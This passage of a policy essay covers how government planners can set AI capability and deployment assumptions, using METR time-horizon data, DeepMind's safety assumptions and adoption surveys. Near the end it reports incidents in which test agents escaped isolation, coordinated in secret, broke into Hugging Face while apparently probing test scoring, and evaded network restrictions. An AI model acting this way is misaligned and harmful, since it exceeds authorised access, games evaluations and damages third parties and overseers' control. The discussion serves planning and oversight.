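A set of scenarios can be badly skewed even if each one is reasonable. In the mid-2000s, the US Homeland Security Council issued 15 National Planning Scenarios for federal, state and local agencies to use in planning and training. Twelve were about terrorism, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. A county that gave each scenario equal time would have spent 80 percent of its exercises on attacks and none on wildfires or accidental chemical spills. Terrorism was an obvious concern after the attacks of September 2001, but wildfire was just as obvious a concern for a county in California.

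AI scenarios can have the same problem. A workshop of security officials tends to produce security scenarios, and experts who vote for interesting futures may reject a dull one that is quite likely. The British and Canadian teams at least said which way their scenarios leaned. In 2026, the Government Office for Science partly corrected its earlier choice by adding Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities.

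The British scenarios still have one bias by design, because they leave out new British policy. In the first edition, the civil servants themselves called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so a hospital or business that used the scenarios as a forecast would probably expect too much trouble.

### Errors the experts share

Scenarios that rely on expert opinion also repeat the experts' mistakes. In 2023, the lowest capability considered plausible for 2030 was AI that only responded to requests. By 2026, AI had already exceeded that, and the Government Office for Science was describing systems that worked with a high degree of autonomy. The first set of scenarios was published only in April 2025, so anyone who started using it then was relying on assumptions that predated the November 2023 AI Safety Summit.

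This mistake did limited harm because the set also contained scenarios with much more capable AI. Having several scenarios was an advantage here, since a department that tested its plans against all five would have been ready for rapid progress, while one that planned around the experts' middle estimate might not have been.

The consistency check can fail too. Experts checked the 2023 scenarios for combinations that could not happen, but they passed one in which AI disrupted the workforce even though its use scored only 3. In 2026, the Government Office for Science raised the score to 5 in the corresponding scenario, because AI could not displace workers on that scale unless many more firms adopted it.

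Comparing different sets of scenarios is a weaker check than it seems, because the same people often work on several of them. Hamish Hobbs, lead author of the OECD paper, also advised on the 2026 British scenarios. The two documents describe some of AI's future abilities in nearly the same words, including what robots will be able to do if progress accelerates. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite the OECD paper, and Cass-Beggs used to run the OECD's foresight work. If all three reports omit something, a planner who reads them will probably overlook it too.

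Planners can look for gaps by checking which combinations of scores no scenario covers. The clearest gap in the British set is very capable AI that few organisations use. A department could write that scenario in a page, with capability at 5 and adoption at 1, and check which of its plans depend on capability and adoption rising together.

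## How large a capability jump to assume

A department that writes its own scenario about very capable AI still has to decide how capable to assume the AI will be. If its protective measure takes a year to build, it needs to estimate how capable the best systems will be a year from now, and the experts it consults will disagree about whether progress will speed up, continue at the same pace or slow down.

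### The case for assuming fast progress

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) bases its argument on past surprises in American foreign policy. The September 2001 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Officials could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly had not planned for the most difficult form they might take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause even greater disruption, possibly this decade.

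Their argument does not depend on a forecast of fast AI progress. They accept that nobody can know how AI will develop, and they address sceptics as well as enthusiasts. They want leaders to work out the hard trade-offs before a crisis and take practical steps now, including some that may look unnecessary until one arrives.

All three examples are surprises that happened. Governments also prepare for crises that never come, and listing those would make the worst case look less urgent. "Assume the worst" also needs a limit, because a planner who assumed the most powerful AI imaginable would conclude that no measure could work, and so would build nothing.

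Sarma and colleagues make a narrower argument that is easier to apply. They want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines because a dangerous capability matters as soon as it exists. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is a concern before any customer can buy it, so officials need staff who can test new systems and access to those systems before release. For jobs and wages, they would instead let policy respond to effects that officials can observe, provided the money and legislation are ready in advance.

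Other calls for early preparation are also based on the harm of being late. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding across its research, that governments must develop the tools they need in a crisis long before it begins. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, argues that uncertainty about advanced AI does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions against the worst outcomes. The harm of being late is a good reason to plan for faster progress than seems most likely, but it does not determine how much faster.

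### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research and explains what the company does because of each.

| Assumption | Implication for safety work |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep building the best AI with today's broad approach: more computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms | Concentrate on safeguards that fit current training methods |
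| AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable people | Use AI to help people supervise AI, because unaided people will not keep up |
| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and it could plausibly be by 2030 | Have safeguards that the company can put in place quickly at any time |
| AI that automates research could make progress accelerate | Speed up safety research with AI too, because there may be little time to react |
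| Capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase | Test safeguards step by step, and leave dangers beyond the next few steps for later |

Shah and colleagues also consider what happens if the first assumption is wrong. If progress with today's approach stalled, much of their research would lose its value, but the danger would shrink as well. If a different approach replaced today's, they would have to rethink many of their plans. A planner can ask the same question about any capability assumption. If AI improves more slowly than assumed, the plan usually wastes money, but if it improves in an unexpected way, the plan may be useless when it is needed.

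The case for continued progress rests largely on computing power, which has grown about fourfold a year in the largest training runs. Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and others, who examined electricity, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a very large network. Sevilla's group concluded that none of these would necessarily prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. But companies would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and presumably would do so only if each new model improved enough on the last.

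Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Shah and colleagues use a standard model from economics, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

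Shah and colleagues cite estimates of λ/β by Ege Erdil and others. The ratio was 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data therefore don't settle whether the ratio is above or below 1. The model also leaves out experiments, which need chips as well as ideas, so it may overestimate the acceleration, but it assumes that nobody adds chips, which makes it underestimate the acceleration.

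### The case for slower progress

Naam uses figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's performance there is "impressive but also dramatically inferior" to what benchmarks and influential forecasts project. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out much of the messiness of ordinary work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam wants forecasters to become "AI empiricists" rather than "AI theorists" now that such data exist.

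He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published enough detail. That is a significant gap, since Anthropic is the company where METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed.

METR's latest results partly support Naam. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's evidence on public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by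 rewarding success, which is much easier to do in programming or mathematics than in choosing a research direction.

Some earlier claims of a slowdown have held up poorly. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* said "some evidence shows improvements in the technology have slowed recently". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon measure, put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models that spring, at around 110 minutes. By February 2026 the best systems had reached about 12 hours. Brookings also argued that more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources, and that argument does not depend on the speed of progress.

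The right assumption depends partly on whether the task has checkable results or requires judgement. A hacker can usually tell whether he has broken into a network, so hacking is close to the kind of work in which AI has improved fastest, and models' weakness at philosophy should not reassure a security agency much. A health department that hopes AI will manage complicated patients should give the weakness in judgement much more weight.

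### Projecting the time horizon

Planners can turn these views into figures with a simple formula. If the time horizon is H0 now and doubles every D months, after t months it will be

H = H0 × 2^(t/D)

The Government Office for Science's figure of about 12 hours for February 2026 can serve as H0. For D, METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the current doubling time at 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland), down from 5.5.

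| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 43 hours | 82 hours |
| Kokotajlo | 4 months | 8 times | 96 hours | 270 hours |
| METR, trend since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 204 hours | 840 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, the range after a year is from just over one week of skilled work to about five. After 18 months, it is from two weeks to five months. The fastest rate gives nearly five times as much as the slowest after a year and ten times as much after 18 months, so the choice of rate matters less if a planner can shorten the lead time.

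Planners should assume the capability they expect AI to have when the measure is ready. An agency that started a year-long project in February 2026 should not have designed it for 12-hour tasks, since even the slowest rate more than triples that figure by the time the project ends. If the agency must then rely on the measure for another six months before replacing it, it should use the 18-month column. The percentile rule can help planners choose the row. A defender for whom a shortfall is much worse than an excess should use one of the faster rates. A ministry that is counting on AI to save money should check that its plan still works at the slowest rate.

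Every projection in the table is above 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements beyond that point were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR records which tasks a system completes, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In the January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. Once a system can do most of those, very little evidence remains to show where its curve crosses 50 percent. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but METR could not have measured a 204-hour horizon precisely in February.

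The starting figure is uncertain too. METR's March note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) estimated that correcting errors in the task lengths might lower the best systems' horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out no change or a cut of up to 60 percent. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 30 percent cut delays every later figure by about two months, and a 60 percent cut by about five. Choosing the wrong doubling time is more serious because its effect keeps growing.

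The growth rate may also overstate progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nearly three of the roughly seven and a half doublings between March 2024 (about four minutes) and February 2026 (12 hours) were in that easy range. This is a reason to give the 89-day rate somewhat less weight as a central estimate, though a cautious defender can still plan for it.

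Planners cannot apply the figures directly to other kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. If that gap persisted, a 96-hour software horizon would correspond to about one to two and a half hours on such tasks. METR also put one Anthropic model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

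The 50 percent success rate used to measure the horizon is too low for a hospital but may be higher than an attacker needs. A criminal who can make a hundred attempts unnoticed may be satisfied with one success in fifty, so he can attempt tasks longer than the published horizon. A defender should consider this before judging a projection too pessimistic.

### If the doubling time shrinks

The projection assumes a constant doubling time, but METR's report on Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast in October 2026 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with great uncertainty, and was confident that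 faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Suppose the doubling time had been four months and shortened in proportion to any speedup in progress. Starting again from 12 hours, the horizon after a year would be about 180 hours if progress were 1.3 times as fast, 770 hours if twice as fast, and over 6,000 hours, or three working years, if three times as fast. These figures are illustrative, because a faster rise on the index METR used might not shorten the doubling time by the same factor. But they show that uncertainty about acceleration can matter more than the choice between the rates in the table.

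METR cautioned that the index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

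Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. A company guarding its model weights could reasonably use that as its severe case. It would be a poor basis for every government plan, because outsiders cannot inspect most of the evidence and Zvi acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

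### Smooth curves and sudden gains

Extrapolation works only if capabilities do not jump. Shah and colleagues assume that they mostly won't, partly because performance averaged over many tasks has tracked computing power fairly well. In one study they cite, researchers could predict scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when computing power increased tenfold. Shah and colleagues found only a few individual tasks on which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent accuracy, and both of their examples involved a roughly tenfold increase in computing power.

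Some jumps in capability come from how researchers measure it. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 60 percent. A researcher who measured the steps would have seen the improvement coming. But as Shah and colleagues admit, the whole task is often what matters, and researchers tend to find the smoother measure only after the jump.

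Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose very quickly in 2026. The benchmark tests whether AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score was 0.5 percent at its release in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. Astra got that score with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, so it is the fair one to compare with earlier scores. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

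This does not refute the smoothness assumption as Shah and colleagues state it. They allow for surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general, and ARC-AGI-3 is one benchmark, whose score passed through 30 percent as it rose. They also claim only that progress is smooth relative to computing power, data and research effort, not calendar time. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because they do not know how much of each went into Astra. But a department works by the calendar. If it had reviewed its assumptions every March, it would have recorded a score near zero and then missed the entire rise.

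Shah and colleagues put off addressing the risk that an AI system's goals might drift as it learns during its work, partly because AI was poor at learning new skills on the spot. They mentioned an earlier version of ARC-AGI as a test of that ability and said developers should keep watching it. The rise in scores in 2026 is a good reason to reconsider the delay, though a high score in unfamiliar games does not show that any system's goals have drifted. Sarma and colleagues warn that scores can also rise because developers target the benchmark, without a matching gain in general ability.

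The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent is a separate problem because it came from changing the software around the same model. Shah and colleagues worry that outsiders could discover such an improvement for a model already in use. Many users could then suddenly gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety. A planner who allows only for new models would overlook this risk.

Shah and colleagues conclude that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins. One simple way is to plan for the system expected some months after the measure is ready. With a four-month doubling time, a six-month margin raises the assumption for a one-year project from 96 hours to 270. The larger margin may be too expensive for some measures, but the planner can then see what the extra protection costs.

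### How good the forecasts have been

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on several benchmarks by June 2022. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected a score of about 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best system scored 50 percent. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, but overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately misleading pictures.

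Experts have made similar mistakes more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

Forecasts of very fast progress have also missed. *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that events were moving at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By that estimate, a development the scenario expected after one year would take about 18 months. Much older predictions failed completely. In 1960, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any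 human work within twenty years.

The assessment of *AI 2027* has since shifted again. Zvi says METR's estimate for Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. The April figure covers a range of predictions, while the November one covers only the speed of AI research. Even so, a planner who treated 65 percent as a fixed discount on all fast forecasts would have been badly wrong about the speed of AI research, which drives the other predictions.

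These errors are a reason to keep the range wide. The underestimates are mostly of performance on well-defined tests, while the worst overestimates are of AI replacing human work in general. The record therefore supports leaning towards the faster rates for dangers that require only well-defined tasks, as many cyberattacks do, but it is much less clear for dangers that require AI to run whole organisations.

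### What to assume about systems that already exist

Planners also need an assumption about present systems, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do. Shah and colleagues point out that a company may miss an ability in its own model that its users later discover. Developers have responded by applying safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, instead of waiting for proof that it exists.

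As a precaution, OpenAI has several times treated a model as having a dangerous level of capability. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework set two such levels. A model at the High level needed safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needed them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

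On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, a first for one of its models. A company that had waited for the firmer finding before strengthening its controls would have left them unchanged for 25 days while its staff worked with the model. OpenAI had made its first High designation in cybersecurity, as a precaution, less than seven months earlier, so anyone who needed a year to prepare for a Critical model would have had to start before then.

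A precaution that proves unnecessary still has drawbacks. The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking, which can inconvenience people who defend networks as well as those who attack them. But the company can relax a safeguard once better tests show it isn't needed, whereas it can't undo a serious attack. This justifies requiring less evidence to apply a safeguard than to remove one.

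"Cannot rule out" is a weak standard unless somebody specifies how hard the company must try to rule things out. A developer could rule out almost everything if its tests are easy, or nothing if they are poor. Shah and colleagues suggest giving a company's safeguard testers full knowledge of how the safeguards work and keeping them separate from the people who built the safeguards.

A later case concerns research ability. According to Zvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra said after reading METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. This was her reading, not a designation by the company. A government would need the unredacted report to judge this for itself. Until it has that, it can reasonably plan as though Cotra is right wherever a mistake would be hard to reverse.

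## How fast a deployment to assume

A government planning for AI needs to make an assumption about who will be using the best systems when its plan takes effect, separate from its assumption about what those systems may be able to do. Different plans may need different deployment assumptions. A system that reads chest scans as well as a radiologist might need five years to get through approval and procurement, while one that breaks into hospital networks could be in use the day after its developer finishes it.

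### Three clocks

Sarma and colleagues separately forecast capability, deployment and transformation, which can begin many years apart. Capability begins when some system has an ability, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment begins when organisations build that ability into products or workflows that many people use, and transformation begins when it measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between countries. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. A computer scientist who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

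The timing of a plan should depend on the development that would make it necessary. Plans to stop dangerous uses should follow the capability clock, because one copy of a model in the wrong hands may be enough to cause harm. Rules for AI in hospitals, and budgets that count on AI to save money, should follow the deployment clock. Unemployment support can follow the transformation clock and mostly wait until job losses are visible. Sarma and colleagues would fund research and train researchers regardless of all three clocks, because stopping and restarting that work is expensive.

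An employment ministry still has to set up that support in advance, because retraining schemes and benefits that workers keep when they change employers take years of legislation and administration. If they take three years, and layoffs follow a year after employers adopt AI, the ministry has to start two years before adoption.

### The case for slow deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow deployment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, even if AI progress does not slow down. Developers still have to turn new methods into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Better methods do little to speed up most of these steps.

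Safety is one of the limits on how fast AI is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because simple models are easier to check. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

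How fast organisations can change also limits deployment. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once without many of them using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Surveys found that most American doctors used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent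 the year before.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, planners have time to watch what happens and many chances to step in. They recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to adapt to unpredicted harms instead of trying to forecast or prevent them all. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and write that it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want society to depend on the models' own safeguards. Their advice is good even for planners who expect fast deployment, because a hospital that can run on paper for three days is better prepared for a cyberattack whether it comes in 2027 or 2037.

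Their timetable is less certain than their advice. The 2025 guide argues that even AI that improves itself would run into limits outside the technology, but it concedes in a footnote that this thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break like the arrival of self-improving AI. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, which is not such a break but makes the possibility of one harder to dismiss.

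The limits also affect some users more than others. A hospital has to satisfy its regulator, insurer and staff before it lets AI treat patients, while a criminal gang needs nobody's approval and can put up with a tool that often fails.

### The case for fast deployment

An office can get AI through an update to software it already pays for, run from data centres that somebody else has built, whereas factory owners had to buy electric motors and rebuild their factories. Sarma and colleagues give two further reasons to expect fast deployment: companies and countries that wait lose ground to their competitors, and a sufficiently capable system could do part of the work of adoption itself, by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job.

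For example, such a system might read a company's files, work out how staff process an order and write the code that connects it to a 20-year-old database. In 2025 people still did much of this work. OpenAI's engineers worked with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations. If AI could do those engineers' jobs, one of the slower steps in deployment would become much faster. AI still could not accept legal liability for a mistake or change a licensing law, so deployment would probably speed up most in lightly regulated office work.

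The two sides interpret ChatGPT's growth differently. It reached 100 million users within two months of launch, which Sarma and colleagues cite as evidence of historically fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious people trying a much-discussed app, and that a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Growth later sped up. By the Government Office for Science's figures, the number of weekly users roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, reaching about 800 million.

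Narayanan and Kapoor have a better objection, which is about how much time people spend using AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The lack of large economic effects so far does not settle how fast a deployment to assume. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but only early, mixed evidence for whole economies. Some economists expect a "J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising around a new technology before their measured productivity rises, so even a technology that will transform the economy could show little effect in its early years.

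### What the surveys measure

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) shows the share answering yes rising from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. The share fluctuated between 17 and 20 percent from December to May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which also reports 37 percent for firms with at least 250 employees.

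Earlier readings are not comparable because the Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and growth figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) imply that just under 10 percent of firms said yes. It then asked about any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. Poleg warns in notes to his chart of the series that the jump comes from the new wording.

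Another survey gives a far higher figure for the same winter. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 companies in four countries. In the United States, 78 percent said their company used some form of AI. Across the four countries, roughly nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. A planner who assumes that "half of firms use AI" by some date has to specify the survey question, because one measure had already passed half while another was still years away from it.

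Surveys of firms may also miss what employees do on their own. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses a supplement to the Census survey, finds that firms that reported using AI that winter employed only 32 percent of workers. Some of the difference probably comes from staff using tools that their managers do not count or know about.

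Firms' own plans have been a decent guide to AI use over the next six months. In the same supplement, firms expected the share using AI to reach 22 percent in that time, and it did. Short trends are less reliable. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported a recent fall in AI use at work, sharpest at the largest firms, and a planner who assumed that fall would continue would have prepared for a decline.

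### Extending the trend

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor in every equal period. The Census survey had 18 users for every 82 non-users in November 2025 and 22 for every 78 in July 2026, so the ratio grew by a factor of about 1.28 in eight months. Half of all firms will use AI when the ratio reaches 1. The number of eight-month periods this takes is

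n = ln(78/22) / ln((22/78) / (18/82)) ≈ 5.05

That is about 40 months from July 2026, or November 2029. Changing the inputs moves the date a great deal.

| Assumption | Half of US firms use AI |
|---|---|
| Growth continues at the rate from 18 to 22 percent | November 2029 |
| Growth is twice as fast | March 2028 |
| Growth returns to the yearly rate seen under the old survey question | October 2028 |
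| The true shares were 17 and 23 percent | September 2028 |
| The true shares were 19 and 21 percent | August 2033 |
| No more than 60 percent of firms ever use AI | April 2031 |

An error of one percentage point in each reading can move the date from 2028 to 2033, and the Bureau's readings varied by three points within six months. The curve also leaves out improvements in AI, which might lead firms to adopt it sooner. As with capability, the choice of date depends on the plan. A ministry preparing for job losses could use one of the 2028 dates, while a finance department counting on extra tax revenue should test its budget against 2033.

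### How much work, and how much supervision

The share of firms using AI doesn't show whether they use it to draft emails or to run their payrolls. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Slides from the National Academies on the same Census survey show that 71 percent of firms that had replaced some tasks with AI had replaced only a small number.

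The contrast is sharper among small businesses. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into core operations. These businesses are not a representative sample, but the gap is still informative.

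Autonomous use lags further behind. In a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 6 percent of the small-business workers who used AI said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

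AI can increase activity much more than output. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users who want it. An economic forecast based on lines of code would have been far too high.

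Users can also misjudge the benefit. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers using early-2025 tools took 19 percent longer to do their work but believed they had been 20 percent faster. Today's tools are much better, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason to measure finished work instead of asking people how much AI helps.

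A useful deployment assumption covers how much AI is allowed to do without human approval, as well as how widely it is used. A health department might assume that by the end of 2028 half of hospitals will use AI to write letters to patients and one in twenty will let it change prescriptions without a pharmacist's approval. The smaller group could easily pose the greater danger, and a survey that recorded only whether each hospital used AI would not identify it.

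### Use inside AI companies

Security planners who watch public adoption will usually be late, because developers use their systems heavily before anyone else can. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced those estimates, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Even so, AI was doing a large part of the work at one AI developer while only about a fifth of American firms reported using it at all.

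An AI system can do harm while it is still being tested. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

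Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. These agents could attack Hugging Face whether or not it had adopted them, so a survey of adoption would not have revealed the risk.

Anthropic disclosed further failures on 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported. The company's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

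Agencies planning for accidents and theft should assume that the risk begins when a developer starts running a system internally. The risk of deliberate misuse begins when outsiders can buy, download or steal the system. These dates may be months apart. Outsiders can rarely tell when internal use begins, which is why some researchers are especially worried about rapid progress inside companies combined with slow deployment everywhere else.

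Sarma and colleagues want developers to track how much of their research AI does, in a format they could share if necessary. A company that shared this information alone might give away secrets to its rivals or attract regulation. They suggest that the industry could agree on common measures, or that governments could arrange for companies to share the information. For security planning, it would also help to know how many agents a company runs at once and what those agents can reach from its network.

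### Releases that companies hold back

Companies can also slow deployment by choice. On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

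A company can also restrict its own use. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press. Extrapolating capability or adoption would not have predicted this, because it depended on what a few managers decided after one incident.

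A department that had built its winter plans around GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed an alternative at a few weeks' notice. Plans that depend on AI's benefits should therefore work with systems that are already available. A security agency, however, has little reason to relax when a company withholds a model. The company still has the weights, which could be stolen, and a competitor under pressure to release something may soon have an equally capable model. Before assuming that a shelved release gives it more time to prepare, the agency should find out whether the company is still running the model and what the model can access.

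## Matching strategies to scenarios

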